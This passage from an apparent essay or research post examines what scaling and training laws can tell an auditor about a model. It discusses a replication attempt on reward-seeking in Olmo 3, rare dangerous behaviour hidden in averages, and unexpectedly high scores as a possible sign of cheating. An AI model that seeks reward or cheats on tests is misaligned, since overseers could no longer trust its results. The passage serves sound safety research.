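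A general tendency may also not appear in a particular model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training rewarded reward-seeking less. A theory of selection would fit this result, but it would also fit the opposite result if the training had rewarded reward-seeking more. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure how strongly training rewards the trait and predict whether it will spread before looking at the trained model.

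### What an average can tell an auditor

An auditor deciding whether one model is safe needs to know its particular faults, which an average can easily hide. Suppose a model's loss is 5 points higher than usual on one token in a million. This raises the average loss by 0.000005, about 1/30,000 of the recent yearly improvement in OpenAI's models. Nobody would see the increase on a graph, even if those tokens came from the one situation in which the model did something dangerous.

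A reliable law can still give an auditor a warning. A driver who knows how much air went into a tyre can use the gas law to tell from the pressure that some has escaped, though not where the leak is. Similarly, if a model does much better on a task than its size and training would suggest, the auditor has a reason to check whether it cheated. A better training method could also explain the result, so the auditor would need to look at what the model did.

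Laws of training can also improve an auditor's starting guesses, so that a smaller share of the claims that pass a test are false. For example, an auditor could use a theory of selection to decide to look for reward-seeking in a model with long and varied reinforcement learning, and could use the order of learning to choose tests of rare distinctions that the model may not have learned. The auditor would still have to test the model itself, because the same theory of selection might have led them to look for reward-seeking in Olmo 3.
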